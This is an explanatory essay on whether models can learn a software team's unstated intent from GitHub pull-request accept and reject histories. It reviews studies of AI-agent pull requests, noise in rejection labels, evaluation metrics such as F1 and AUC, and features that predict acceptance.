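# Can models learn a team's unstated intent from its accept and reject history?

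## Pull requests, decisions and unstated intent

A pull request is a proposal to change a software project's code, submitted for review. The people in charge of the project either merge it into the code or close it without merging. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, records each proposal and its outcome. Teams seldom write down everything they want from changes to their code, but they reveal some of it whenever they accept one change and turn down another. A machine-learning model can train on that history. How much it can learn about the team's wishes depends on what the record contains and on the nature of those wishes.

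### From submission to decision

A repository holds a project's code and the full history of changes to it. *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* (Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2014) describes how contributors who cannot change the main repository propose changes to it. A contributor makes a copy of the repository, called a fork, and edits the copy. The contributor then opens a pull request, which names the branch (line of development) that holds the changes and the branch that should receive them. GitHub displays the difference between the two branches next to the contributor's description.

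Many projects use continuous integration, a service that builds the software with the proposed change and runs the project's tests on it. Reviewers read the change, comment on particular lines and ask for alterations, and on a public project any GitHub user may take part. The contributor responds by adding changes to the same branch, which reviewers can then review. This may happen several times or not at all. According to GitHub's reference page *pull requests*, a merge box on the pull request's page lists whatever still blocks the merge, such as a missing approval.

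The project's maintainers, who can merge or close pull requests, make the final decision. According to Gousios and colleagues, pull requests were new because they separated writing a change from deciding whether to accept it. A maintainer may close a request because it is a duplicate, redundant or uninteresting.

Practice is looser when the author is an AI coding agent, a program that writes and submits changes from a short instruction. Russo (2026) points out in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that a maintainer, a bot or the developer who launched the agent may merge or close the request. In the 2,807 public repositories of his source data, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening, and only 39.7% of all agent pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. A pull request recorded as accepted can therefore have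 been debated at length or merged without discussion.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, distinguish five roles of pull requests: grouping changes for merging, letting reviewers inspect them, recording why a change was made and why the team took or refused it, showing who is accountable, and giving outsiders a way to contribute. If pull requests reliably recorded the team's reasons, there would be little left to infer, but Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, found no clear reason in most of the rejected requests they read.

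### Decision, rule and reason

Suppose a team maintains a library that other programs use to read measurements from sensors. It runs on small devices such as thermostats and door locks, which have very little storage, so the team wants the installed library to stay small. Everyone on the team knows this, but nobody has written it down.

A newcomer opens a pull request that adds support for another date format using a large outside package. The tests pass, but a maintainer closes the request with a polite thank-you. A month later, someone else proposes the same feature in forty lines of plain code, and the maintainer merges it.

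A model might learn from such a history to predict whether the team will accept a new pull request. It can give an accurate probability without having learned the team's reasons. For example, it might learn that requests are rejected when they add a dependency (an outside package the library needs to run), or when they come from first-time contributors. If first-time contributors are the people who add dependencies, either pattern would predict the team's decisions.

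A model might also learn the rule, which describes the kind of change the team accepts and here could be "no new dependencies". A person can read a rule, dispute it and apply it to a change that does not exist yet, but cannot do any of this with a bare probability. The reason for the rule is the team's goal, in this case a package that fits on small devices.

The rule and the reason behind it lead to the same decision on both requests above, and they may keep doing so for years. Then a contributor offers to replace 200 kilobytes of the team's own code with a 10-kilobyte dependency. The rule forbids this, although the team would want the change. Another contributor adds a two-megabyte table of time zones and no dependency. The rule allows this, but the library no longer fits on the door lock. A model trained on a history without such cases could predict every past decision correctly and still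 get both of these wrong.

The three targets also need different tests. For the decision, researchers hide part of the history from the model and count how many of the hidden outcomes it predicts correctly, as Gousios and colleagues did with their classifiers in 2014. Researchers can test a rule the same way by applying it to the hidden cases, and they can ask maintainers whether they recognise it. The reason is harder to check. If the rule and the reason imply the same decision in every recorded case, scoring against the record can't distinguish them, so researchers need an unusual new case or have to ask the team.

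Whether a model needs to learn the reasons behind a team's decisions depends on how it is used. Predicting the decision is enough for a tool that sorts a review queue, but an agent that writes new code will eventually encounter a case like the time-zone table, where it needs to know the reason.

### Unwritten, tacit and unsettled intent

The size limit is unwritten, but any maintainer could state it in one sentence. Asking would take a minute, which is easier than having a model infer the limit from thousands of past decisions. Projects often lack written rules, at least about AI contributions. Russo looked for such rules in 316 repositories that had received pull requests from both agents and people between December 2024 and July 2025. Only 7 had one in force when an agent's request arrived, whereas 169 had a file of instructions for agents. More projects have adopted policies since then.

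Some intent is harder to put into words. Michael Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by observing that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was that people can pick out a face they know from a thousand others but usually cannot say how. Maintainers are often in this position about code. The small-device team's maintainers might reject a new function because it does not fit the library's style, and agree with one another on nearly every such case, yet be unable to define that style in a way a newcomer could use. Written rules also depend on this kind of judgement. Treude and Baltes report that the project behind the programming language Rust accepts code from language models only if it is, among other things, "noncritical, high-quality, well-tested", and someone still has to judge whether the code is high-quality.

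When a team's intent is tacit, its past decisions may reveal more about it than an interview would. Polanyi discussed a police method in which witnesses who cannot describe a face build a likeness by choosing noses, mouths and other features from a collection of pictures. Accepting and rejecting changes is a little like that. But Polanyi added that the witnesses still cannot tell how they match the pictures to their memory. Similarly, a model might reproduce the maintainers' taste quite well without giving anyone a rule they could write into a guide.

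Sometimes the team has not yet settled its intent. Suppose a manufacturer brings out a device with far more storage, and the small-device team has never discussed whether to add bulkier features for it. One maintainer merges such a feature and another closes a similar one. A model might still predict the next outcome from who is on duty, but any rule it offered as the team's wish would be made up, because the team does not have one yet. The useful output here would be a question to the maintainers. Teams sometimes decide what they want during the review itself. Gousios and colleagues noted that some projects use pull requests to discuss requirements and design while a feature is still being built.

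The record doesn't show which kind of intent lies behind a decision. A rejection without comment looks the same whether the maintainer had a reason they could have stated in one line, a feeling about style, or no fixed view.

### Why the question has become practical

Over months on a project, a person learns what the team wants but hasn't written down. An agent often starts a task with little more than an instruction, the code and whatever files the team has left for it. More than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Those pull requests numbered 110 million, about six times the March total. GitHub treats the count as a minimum because it includes only agents the company can detect (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110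 million pull requests*).

The number of reviewers has not grown as fast. Treude and Baltes cite Faros AI, a vendor of developer analytics, which compared periods of low and high AI use in the same organisations. In the periods of high use, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and organisations merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review. Treude and Baltes did not reproduce these figures from the vendor. If the measurements are roughly right, an agent that could predict what a team will not want would save reviewers a good deal of work.

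Much of the research on agent pull requests uses a single dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories, up to 1 August 2025. Five agents wrote them: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Li, Zhang and Hassan identified agents by their bot accounts, by labels that the agent platforms attach and by traces in the data stored with each change. The dataset therefore misses pull requests from agents that left none of these signs.

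AIDev holds the title, description, dates and outcome of every pull request in the dataset. A curated subset also includes comments, reviews, the changed lines, linked issues and a full timeline of events. It covers 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories that more than 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). Counts for the full release differ slightly between papers, and Russo gives 930,292 pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced an earlier version with 456,535.

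The dataset is large but has few agent pull requests for most repositories, which limits its use for learning what one team wants. The curated subset averages 12 per repository, and Russo found only 404 of the 2,807 repositories with ten or more. Researchers who want a longer history of a team have to add its human pull requests. Codex accounts for 21,799 of the subset's 33,596 pull requests, so pooled results are largely results about Codex. The data are also old for this field. They describe the agents of early and mid-2025, and at the September 2026 rate, agents open as many pull requests in about six hours as the full dataset contains.

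### How researchers score a prediction

The base rate is the share of all pull requests that a team accepts. If the team accepts 80 out of 100, the base rate is 80%, and a model that always predicts "accepted" is right 80% of the time.

Suppose a better model predicts acceptance for 85 of those 100, and the team accepted 75 of the 85. Precision is the share of the model's "accepted" predictions that were correct, here 75 of 85, or 88%. Recall is the share of accepted requests that the model predicted would be accepted, here 75 of 80, or 94%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), here 0.91. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low.

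F1 overstates a model's performance when the base rate is high. A model that always answers "accepted" has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100% on the same requests, for an F1 of 0.89, though it never catches a rejection. The better model catches 10 of the 20 rejections, but its F1 is only 0.02 higher. Real acceptance rates show the same effect. Nakashima and colleagues studied requests in AIDev's popular repositories, counting merged requests as accepted and those closed without merging as rejected, and leaving out those still open. The last column below is calculated from their rates.

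| Author of the pull request | Merged or closed pull requests | Base rate | F1 of always predicting "accepted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% | 0.92 |
| Human | 6,149 | 82.6% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% | 0.85 |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% | 0.83 |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% | 0.71 |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% | 0.71 |

An F1 of 0.90 would thus be a real achievement on Copilot's requests and worse than no model at all on Codex's.

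AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a model gives a random accepted pull request a higher score than a random rejected one. If two accepted requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two rejected ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the model ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing and always answering "accepted" both give 0.5, whatever the base rate.

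The odds ratio describes a single feature of pull requests, not a whole model. Suppose 50 of the 100 requests include tests and the team accepts 45 of them, for odds of 45 to 5, or 9. Of the 50 without tests, it accepts 35, for odds of 35 to 15, or about 2.3. Dividing 9 by 2.3 gives an odds ratio of about 3.9. The chance of acceptance rises from 70% to 90%, so requests with tests are not 3.9 times as likely to be accepted.

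## What an accept or reject label records

All of these scores compare a prediction with a label, which researchers usually take straight from GitHub's record of merged and closed pull requests. But pull requests often close for reasons that have little to do with what the team wants, and a maintainer may merge one only after fixing it.

### Ways a pull request can close

People usually take a rejection to mean that a maintainer read a change and decided against it. This kind of rejection can teach a model the most about the team, but the objection may not concern the change's goal. Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, describe a reviewer who turned down a fix for a broken installation because the contributor had edited the wrong build system. The team may still have wanted the installation fixed.

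If a pull request fails a continuous integration test and the contributor doesn't fix the error, a maintainer may close it before anyone considers the idea, even if the team would have welcomed the feature.

Maintainers close other requests because the team already has the changes. Two contributors may fix the same bug, or a maintainer may combine several changes into one request. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, quote a maintainer who closed a request because another one "consolidates all GFQL code changes into a single PR", so the team wanted at least the substance of the change it rejected.

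Many pull requests stall for lack of attention. Rahman and colleagues collected 14,234 pull requests from 19 large open-source projects that use a stale bot, a program that labels a request after 60 days without activity and closes it after another seven. They read 1,500 of the general comment threads to find out why the requests had stalled. In 76.6% of them, the main problem was that someone had not replied, followed up or given usable feedback. In two threads (0.13%), it was explicit rejection. The reviewers needed to act next in 32.9% of cases, the author in 20.3%, and both in 35.1%. The researchers also read 1,452 threads of comments on particular lines of code, and in 14.4% of these the participants had settled the issues and only the final approval was missing. Not every stalled request is closed, but those that are get the same label as a refusal.

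Agents can withdraw their own work in the same way. Devin closes its requests after seven days of inactivity, and Nakashima and colleagues attributed 32.1% of the rejections of Devin's requests to inactivity, compared with 2.8% for requests written by people.

Some developers submit requests without wanting them merged. One developer in Nakashima and colleagues' sample explained that a request was "just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this". Such cases are rare in most samples but may be common in some kinds of work. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied changes to the configuration files that set up cloud servers, networks and permissions. They estimate that 28.7% of the rejected requests from humans were not intended for merging (95% confidence interval 14.5% to 42.9%).

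A maintainer may also reject a pull request because of its author or how the author worked. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined 1,786 requests that 76 open-source projects had flagged as "AI slop" (low-quality generated contributions). Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases and the author's profile in 82, for example a new account that had opened several requests in a short time. In another 117, they said only that the request looked AI-generated. Maintainers might have merged some of this code if a trusted colleague had submitted it.

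Finally, some requests labeled as rejected were actually accepted. A maintainer can copy a contributor's changes into the project with Git, the version-control program underneath GitHub, and GitHub may not register this as a merge. Gousios and colleagues wrote four rules to detect such cases automatically, then read 350 requests that still counted as unmerged and found that 19% had been merged. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) relies on GitHub's merge date alone, so it would count such a request as a rejection.

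If a maintainer closes a request without a word, any of these causes may be behind it.

### How many rejections have a visible reason

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, tried to separate the causes by hand. They began with 11,048 closed agent requests in AIDev, from repositories with at least 500 stars. They removed 1,249 that had no human comments, then drew 353 rejected and 364 merged requests from the remaining 9,799. Two annotators independently coded each request from its comments, test results, commits (saved sets of changes) and the circumstances in which it was closed. Their agreement on the rejections was high, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

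The annotators attributed 126 of the 353 rejections (35.7%) to clear failures by the agent. Another 110 (31.2%) had workflow causes, such as duplicates, superseded changes, inactivity and test submissions. The annotators found no visible reason for the other 117 (33.1%).

Peralta and colleagues counted a rejection as an agent failure if checks or tests failed, or if a reviewer wrote that the change did not work. They had no separate category for code that works but isn't what the team wants. The 35.7% is therefore not the share of changes that the teams disliked, and the study did not measure how many rejections express a team's preferences. Even the failures involve some guesswork, since a maintainer who closed a request with a failing test might have closed it even if the test had passed.

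Peralta and colleagues say that the requests without a reason often closed without comments, even though their filter had already removed requests with no human comments. Either the filter missed some, or people had commented without addressing the decision. In both cases, the presence of a human comment was a poor guide to whether the record contained a reason.

The causes of rejection also varied by agent. Failures accounted for 47.8% of Codex's rejections but 24.2% of Devin's, while workflow causes accounted for 45.1% of Devin's. The same label may therefore mean different things depending on which agent wrote the request.

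Human pull requests were already going unmerged for workflow reasons, or without a clear reason, by 2014. Gousios and colleagues read 350 unmerged requests for a study published that year. Other work on the code had overtaken 27% of them. Another 16% were duplicates, unnecessary or put off until later, and 9% did not follow the project's procedures. The implementation was wrong, missing or contrary to project standards in 13%, and tests failed in 1%. The researchers could find no reason for 15%.

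Later studies of agent requests give very different figures for silence. Nakashima and colleagues read 654 rejected requests, 109 each from five agents and from people. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) and *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) cover only agents' rejected bug fixes. All three studies used AIDev.

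| Study | Rejected requests | What the coders examined | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gousios and colleagues | 350 by people | Discussion | 15% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654 by five agents and people | Review discussion | 67.9% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes by four agents | Discussion, test results, outside material | 49.3% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 by five agents | Comments, test results, commits, closing context | 33.1% |
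| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes by five agents | Description, code, comments, commits, linked issues | 8.6% |

The last figure combines 4.0% that closed without an explanation and 4.6% that nobody reviewed.

The two studies of bug fixes show how much the method matters. Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex, but this explains little of the gap, because without Codex the share in Alam and colleagues' study would still be only about 10% (24 of 235, calculated from the counts for each agent). The studies differ more in how hard the coders looked for a reason outside the conversation. Alam and colleagues followed the links from a request to the bug report behind it and checked whether another merged request had resolved the bug. They explained 22.1% of the rejections this way, while Abujadallah and colleagues classed only 5.9% as superseded. Abujadallah and colleagues' coders also agreed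 less often, with a kappa of 0.605 against 0.82, and a third person had to settle 93 of the 306 cases.

Nakashima and colleagues relied on the review discussion and had no category for failed tests. This matters a great deal for Codex, because Alam and colleagues attributed 50 of 91 rejected Codex fixes to failing tests. Nakashima and colleagues found no reason for 82.6% of Codex rejections, while Peralta and colleagues, who also examined test results, found none for 35.4%. The samples also differ. Claude Code and Codex have equal weight in the sample Nakashima and colleagues used, whereas Devin and Codex account for three quarters of the rejections that Peralta and colleagues read.

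A study may therefore report few cases without a reason because its researchers reconstructed reasons from other evidence when maintainers gave none. A model could reconstruct some reasons too, if its training data include test results and links between requests. With only the changed code and the label, it would have less evidence than the coders who found no reason for two thirds of the cases.

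Explicit objections are rare in all of these samples. Alam and colleagues found that maintainers had turned down 4.9% of the fixes after review and revision. Ehsani and colleagues classed 4% of rejections as unwanted features. In Nakashima and colleagues' data, the reasons that most clearly express a preference are poor design, excessive size or complexity, lack of value or interest to the project, and distrust of AI code, which together account for 4.6% of rejections of agent submissions and 8.3% of rejections of human ones. Barrak and colleagues had a language model label 38,262 rejected infrastructure requests and corrected its shares with a human audit. They estimate that explicit rejection by a maintainer accounts for 5.0% of the human requests and 6.4% of those openly attributed to agents, though the audit contained only 19 explicit rejections and the true shares could be around twice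 as high.

These figures are lower limits, because a maintainer may object to a request but close it without giving a reason. A slop flag shows that a maintainer objected, yet maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the 1,779 requests flagged as slop. (Raskin and colleagues write in their summary that "most" had none, but their count comes to a quarter.) More than three quarters of the unexplained cases came from two projects, so giving no reason may be partly a habit of particular teams.

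### What a merge records

Peralta and colleagues found that 288 of the 364 merged requests (79.1%) had no visible round of feedback and revision. The agent may have given the team exactly what it wanted, or nobody may have looked closely, which is plausible given how many agent requests merge within minutes of opening.

In 56 cases (15.4%) a reviewer had helped. In half of these the agent revised its work after the reviewer's feedback, and in the rest the reviewer changed the code directly. The remaining 20 cases (5.5%) had too little evidence to tell whether a reviewer had helped. Reviewers helped before 29 of Copilot's 49 merges but only one of Codex's 167. Without Codex, the share of merges with reviewer help rises to 28%.

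The reviewers mostly added missing tests, fixed the continuous integration configuration, or made the code follow the repository's conventions, all things a team often leaves unwritten. They seldom had to repair the core function. What a model learns from a repaired pull request depends on which version of the code it sees. If the training data pair the agent's first version with the label "accepted", the model learns that a change without tests is fine. The final version is a better example, but it doesn't show which part the team insisted on. The difference between the two versions does show this, so the model may learn more about the team from that difference than from the label.

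Review comments contain similar evidence. In the data behind *Understanding Dominant Themes*, 2,035 accepted agent requests received 12,191 review comments, about 6.0 each, and 483 rejected ones received 2,558, or 5.3 each. Reviewers thus asked for changes, raised doubts and discussed alternatives at least as much on requests they accepted as on those they rejected, and a record of merges alone includes none of this.

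### Decisions with recorded reasons

In the Go programming language project, by contrast, anyone who wants to change the language, its core libraries or its tools first submits a written proposal. Maintainers and contributors discuss it in public, and before the final decision a maintainer usually announces whether it is likely to be accepted or declined. Kondo, Alfadel and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical study on declined proposals*, collected 785 decided proposals and were able to give a reason for each of the 448 that the project had declined.

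| Reason for declining | Share |
|---|---|
| Impractical, or too costly for the benefit | 22.8% |
| Obsolete, absorbed by another proposal or stalled | 18.1% |
| Too few uses | 13.2% |
| Against Go's principles | 11.4% |
| Good alternatives already exist | 10.3% |
| Based on a misunderstanding of Go | 9.4% |
| Duplicate | 8.7% |
| No consensus | 5.8% |
| Licence problem | 0.4% |

Cost, limited use, principles and existing alternatives together account for 58% of the decisions. In these cases the maintainers weighed the change against what they want Go to be. For example, one maintainer wrote that a feature "should be done as a third-party package" before the team would consider it for the standard library. A reader can learn from this comment that features should be tried outside the standard library first, and can guess that the maintainers want to keep the library small, but could learn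 neither from a pull request closed without comment.

Part of the contrast comes from the kind of decision. Go proposals concern the design of a language, where a mistake is hard to undo, and Go has an unusually strict process for them. The same maintainers may well write less about an ordinary bug fix.

Kondo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from 2022–23, could predict the outcome. They used 260 proposals that maintainers had decided after the model's training data ended, 142 of them declined. From the title and description alone, the model reached an F1 of 0.67 for the class "declined", while always answering "declined" would have scored 0.71. However, the model's precision and recall imply that it got about 66% of the cases right, against 55% for the constant answer. Its F1 rose to 0.72 with the first quarter of the comments and to 0.88 with all comments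 up to the announcement of the likely decision.

That last score is high partly because the maintainers had often stated their objections by then, so the model could read their reasons without having to infer them from earlier decisions. Current models would probably do better on the descriptions alone, but comparing the conditions still shows how much of the useful information was in the discussion.

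### A hundred rejections

Suppose the team with the small-device library has rejected 100 pull requests, for causes in the same proportions as in the study by Ehsani and colleagues. They drew 600 rejected agent pull requests from AIDev and could still open 562 of them. The table below shows the causes scaled to 100 rejections, and its last column gives what a model might learn if it took every rejection to mean that the team did not want the change.

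| What happened | Rejections | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the request | 41 | Avoid changes that maintainers don't get round to reading |
| Another request did the same work | 25 | Avoid changes that several people attempt |
| Tests or the build failed | 18 | Avoid changes that are hard to get through the tests |
| The code was wrong or incomplete | 6 | Avoid features that contributors find difficult |
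| Maintainers did not want the feature | 4 | Avoid features like this one |
| Other causes, such as trial requests, the wrong branch or licence concerns | 6 | Nothing consistent |

Only the four unwanted features clearly support the lesson, and even that count may be too high. In Ehsani and colleagues' examples of the category, one maintainer said the request was too old and already superseded, and another wanted a request split into smaller ones.

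Duplicates can mislead the model most. Suppose the library crashes when a sensor returns no reading, and five contributors each send a fix. The team merges one and closes the other four. Fixes for this crash now have a 20% acceptance rate in the record, far below the team's usual 80%, so the model learns to avoid a change that the team wanted. A more flexible model might find that the merged fix differs from the others only in having arrived first.

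Failed tests can cause a similar error. If the team's test service has no real sensors attached, changes to the code that communicates with sensors will fail more often than changes to the documentation. A model given only the code and the label may infer that the team has little interest in supporting new sensors. If the model is also given the test results, it can account for these failures.

The 41 requests that nobody reviewed are harder to interpret. The label would be correct for as many as 45 of the 100 rejections if all 41 were closed because of an unstated objection, and for four if none were. The label cannot narrow this range. Most of the 41 probably reflect inattention, since Ehsani and colleagues say that such requests often closed automatically or after long inactivity. But a maintainer may also close a hopeless request without comment because the problem seems too obvious to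 explain, and discarding all unreviewed requests would remove these refusals too.

Nakashima and colleagues tested simple rules for filtering out rejections without a stated reason. One removes requests that their authors closed within seven days, and another removes those closed within 45 days by someone who had left no comment. The first did best overall, with an average F1 of 0.69 across the cases with and without a reason. The researchers chose the time limits using the same 654 requests they used to measure performance, so the rules may do worse on other data.

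A careful learner could remove the duplicates and trial requests, attribute the failures to the tests, and treat the 41 silent closures as unlabelled. That would leave four clear examples of what the team does not want, and none about changes that nobody proposed. At that rate, the team would have to reject 2,500 requests to provide 100 clear examples.

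## Which features predict acceptance

A rejected pull request seldom comes with a stated objection, but GitHub records who wrote it, how many lines it changed, how long it stayed open and who closed it. Researchers spent much of the 2010s relating such features to whether pull requests were accepted. Their studies measured how maintainers treated one another's work before agents arrived, when people and a few simple bots wrote the pull requests. Programs could not yet describe the purpose of a change, so researchers had to reduce each request to a list of numbers.

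### The largest study

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Pull Request Decisions Explained*, analysed 3,347,937 pull requests that 11,230 GitHub projects had decided by June 2019. They found 94 features linked to acceptance in 26 earlier papers and added one of their own: whether the person who submitted the request also closed it, by merging or rejecting it.

Some of the 95 features nearly duplicated others, applied only to certain requests or had too many missing values. The main model uses the remaining 46 and covers 1,765,730 requests. It is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

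log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆x₄₆ + u

Here p is the chance that the project accepts the request, so p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each x is a feature's value, and each b is that feature's weight. The last term, u, varies by project and raises or lowers the odds of all the project's requests by the same factor. Statisticians call the b terms fixed effects and u a random effect, and they call a model with both "mixed".

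The weights are the same for every project. If one team welcomes large changes and another dislikes them, size still gets a single weight, and u reflects only that one team accepts more requests overall. The results therefore describe what teams have in common and can't show how their wishes differ.

To make the weights comparable, Zhang and colleagues took logarithms of the counts and durations and rescaled every feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio for one unit. A request that is average on every feature, in an average project, has odds of 21.1 to 1, or a 95% chance of acceptance. The odds ratio for time open is 0.61, so an otherwise average request that stays open one unit longer has odds of 12.9 to 1, or 93%.

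The researchers ranked the features by their share of explained variance, which is roughly how much the model's fit depends on a feature once all the others are in the model. Five features account for 83% of the explained variance. The shares add up to 100% however well the model predicts, but it predicts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82 on the most recent tenth of the requests.

| Feature | Share of explained variance | Odds ratio per unit |
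|---|---|---|
| Submitter and closer are the same person | 31.2% | 0.52 |
| Time open | 21.1% | 0.61 |
| Number of requests the closer had reviewed in the project | 13.5% | 1.53 |
| The request has comments | 12.0% | 0.63 |
| The author is a core team member | 5.3% | 1.29 |

The next five features add 12%, and the other 36 share the last 5%.

### Why closing your own request lowers the odds

One might expect people to approve their own work, yet the first odds ratio is far below 1. Authors closed 43.6% of the requests themselves, and for a feature that splits the data almost in half, the step from "someone else" to "the same person" is about two units. The odds ratio for the whole step is therefore around 0.27 (0.52 squared) if the other features stay the same. The raw acceptance rates point the same way, though less strongly:

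| | Author closed the request | Someone else closed it |
|---|---|---|
| With comments | 74.5% | 82.1% |
| Without comments | 88.3% | 93.3% |

GitHub's permissions probably explain this. Anyone can close their own pull request, but as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in a 2021 preprint, only core members can also merge it. When outsiders close their own requests, they are almost always withdrawing them, perhaps because a test failed or a comment revealed a mistake. Core members made 85.7% of the self-closed requests, and their requests are generally accepted more often. This hides part of the effect in the raw rates, so the gap widens once the model accounts for core membership.

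Permissions probably also explain why the closer's review experience ranks third, since this feature seems to identify authors who were able to merge. Among requests that authors closed themselves, it accounts for 31% of the explained variance, and each one-unit increase nearly triples the odds of acceptance. Among requests that someone else closed, it accounts for none of the explained variance. If experienced reviewers judged code differently from inexperienced ones, the feature should matter in this second group too.

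Zhang and colleagues fitted the same model separately to the two groups, each of about a million requests:

| Feature | Share when the author closed the request | Share when someone else did |
|---|---|---|
| Closer's review experience | 31% | 0% |
| Time open | 19% | 44% |
| The request has comments | 10% | 27% |
| The author is a core team member | 9% | 1% |
| Number of commits | 4% | 10% |

Shares from different models are only roughly comparable, but these differences are large. The right-hand column is more useful for learning what a team wants, because it covers requests where one person judged another's work. Core membership hardly matters in that column, so the usual summary of this research, that the author's standing counts for more than the code, depends heavily on requests that authors decided themselves. The features that do matter in the right-hand column describe how the review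 went.

### The author, the review and the change

Zhang and colleagues group their features into those of developers (52% of the explained variance), pull requests (46%) and projects (about 1%). Separating the features into facts about the author, traces of the review and the content of the change is more useful for studying intent. The share given below for each of these groups is the sum of its features' shares in the main model, which has 46 features.

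| Group | Main features | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Core membership, earlier requests, age of the account | 7% |
| Traces of the review | Who closed the request, time open, comments, commits | 87% |
| Content of the change | Files and lines changed, tests, length of the description, a "#" tag (usually a link to an issue) | 3% |
| Project and tools | Use of continuous integration, popularity, number of open requests | 3% |

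A few features could go in more than one row. The number of commits, for example, reflects both the original change and later revisions. Moving it would make little difference, since it accounts for only 4.5%.

Features recorded during review predict the outcome well because they partly reflect the decision as the team makes it. Among requests with comments, those with positive language were accepted more often, probably in part because reviewers thank people whose work they are about to merge. Requests that stay open longer are more likely to be rejected, partly because neglected requests stay open a long time before they are closed. Dey and Mockus (2020), in *Effect of Technical and Social Factors on Pull Request Quality*, studied 470,925 requests to popular packages on npm, the main library of reusable JavaScript code. A request's age was the strongest predictor, and the chance of acceptance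 fell sharply after about 20 days.

Whether a higher number of commits predicts acceptance or rejection depends on when the commits are counted. Zhang and colleagues counted them when a request was opened and again when it was closed. Requests with more commits at opening were more likely to be rejected, presumably because they contained larger changes. Requests with more commits at closing were more likely to be accepted, since contributors add commits when they respond to reviewers. Earlier studies disagreed about the direction of the association, probably because they counted commits at different times.

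Comments are also ambiguous. Dey and Mockus found that general discussion lowered the odds of acceptance, while comments on particular lines of code raised them. A reviewer who corrects individual lines has often accepted the idea already. A model could learn a lot about the team from the content of such comments, but a count of comments leaves that content out.

Automated tests are a closer measure of what the team wants. In projects with continuous integration, the share of failed builds accounted for 18% of the explained variance, with an odds ratio of 0.65 per unit. A test is an expectation that someone has written down, so a failure shows that the change broke something the team cared about, but it reflects intent the team has already stated.

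None of these traces exists when an agent is deciding what to write. Zhang and colleagues note that only one of the five leading features, core membership, is available at submission.

Facts about a request's author, such as core membership, are available in time to predict a decision, but an agent can't change them by writing better code. They also reveal little about intent by themselves. If the small-device team accepts 95% of one member's requests, either the team trusts her or she knows what it wants, but the acceptance rate doesn't show what the team wants.

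Content features are the group that could contain the team's preferences in a usable form, but they account for the smallest share of the explained variance. One of them, how often the project had recently changed the files that a request touches, comes close to measuring a priority, because a team may well want changes in the area it is working on. Before June 2016, this feature accounted for 7% of the explained variance, and each one-unit increase raised the odds of acceptance by 30%. After June 2018, in the same projects, it accounted for none of the explained variance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that work spreads out as projects mature, so activity in one area no longer indicates what the team wants.

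The project features look weak partly because u already accounts for lasting differences between projects. Dey and Mockus's model had no such term, and the share of earlier requests that a repository had accepted was among its three strongest predictors.

### Does the quality of the code matter?

Maintainers say that the content of a change matters, so it would be surprising if it had little effect on acceptance. In a 2015 survey of maintainers by Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues, the most important factors were code quality, test cases and the importance of the area that the change targeted, according to *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues, 2019).

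Lenarduzzi and colleagues tested whether code quality affects acceptance, using 36,344 pull requests from 28 Java projects, 53% of them accepted. They ran PMD, which checks code against several hundred general rules, and counted the warnings of each kind that a request introduced. There were 4.7 million warnings of 253 kinds. For each project, they trained eight types of classifier to predict acceptance from these counts. The average AUCs were between 0.498 and 0.513, and random guessing would score 0.5. Separating the warnings by severity did not improve the predictions, and they concluded that code quality does not influence acceptance at all.

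The counts show a weak but real association between warnings and acceptance. Teams accepted 48% of requests with warnings (10,563 of 21,791) and 61% of those without (8,558 of 14,086). The researchers infer that the two are independent because they report a chi-squared result of 0.12. However, the chi-squared statistic for these counts is about 518, far more than chance would produce. The 0.12 figure matches their phi coefficient, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1.

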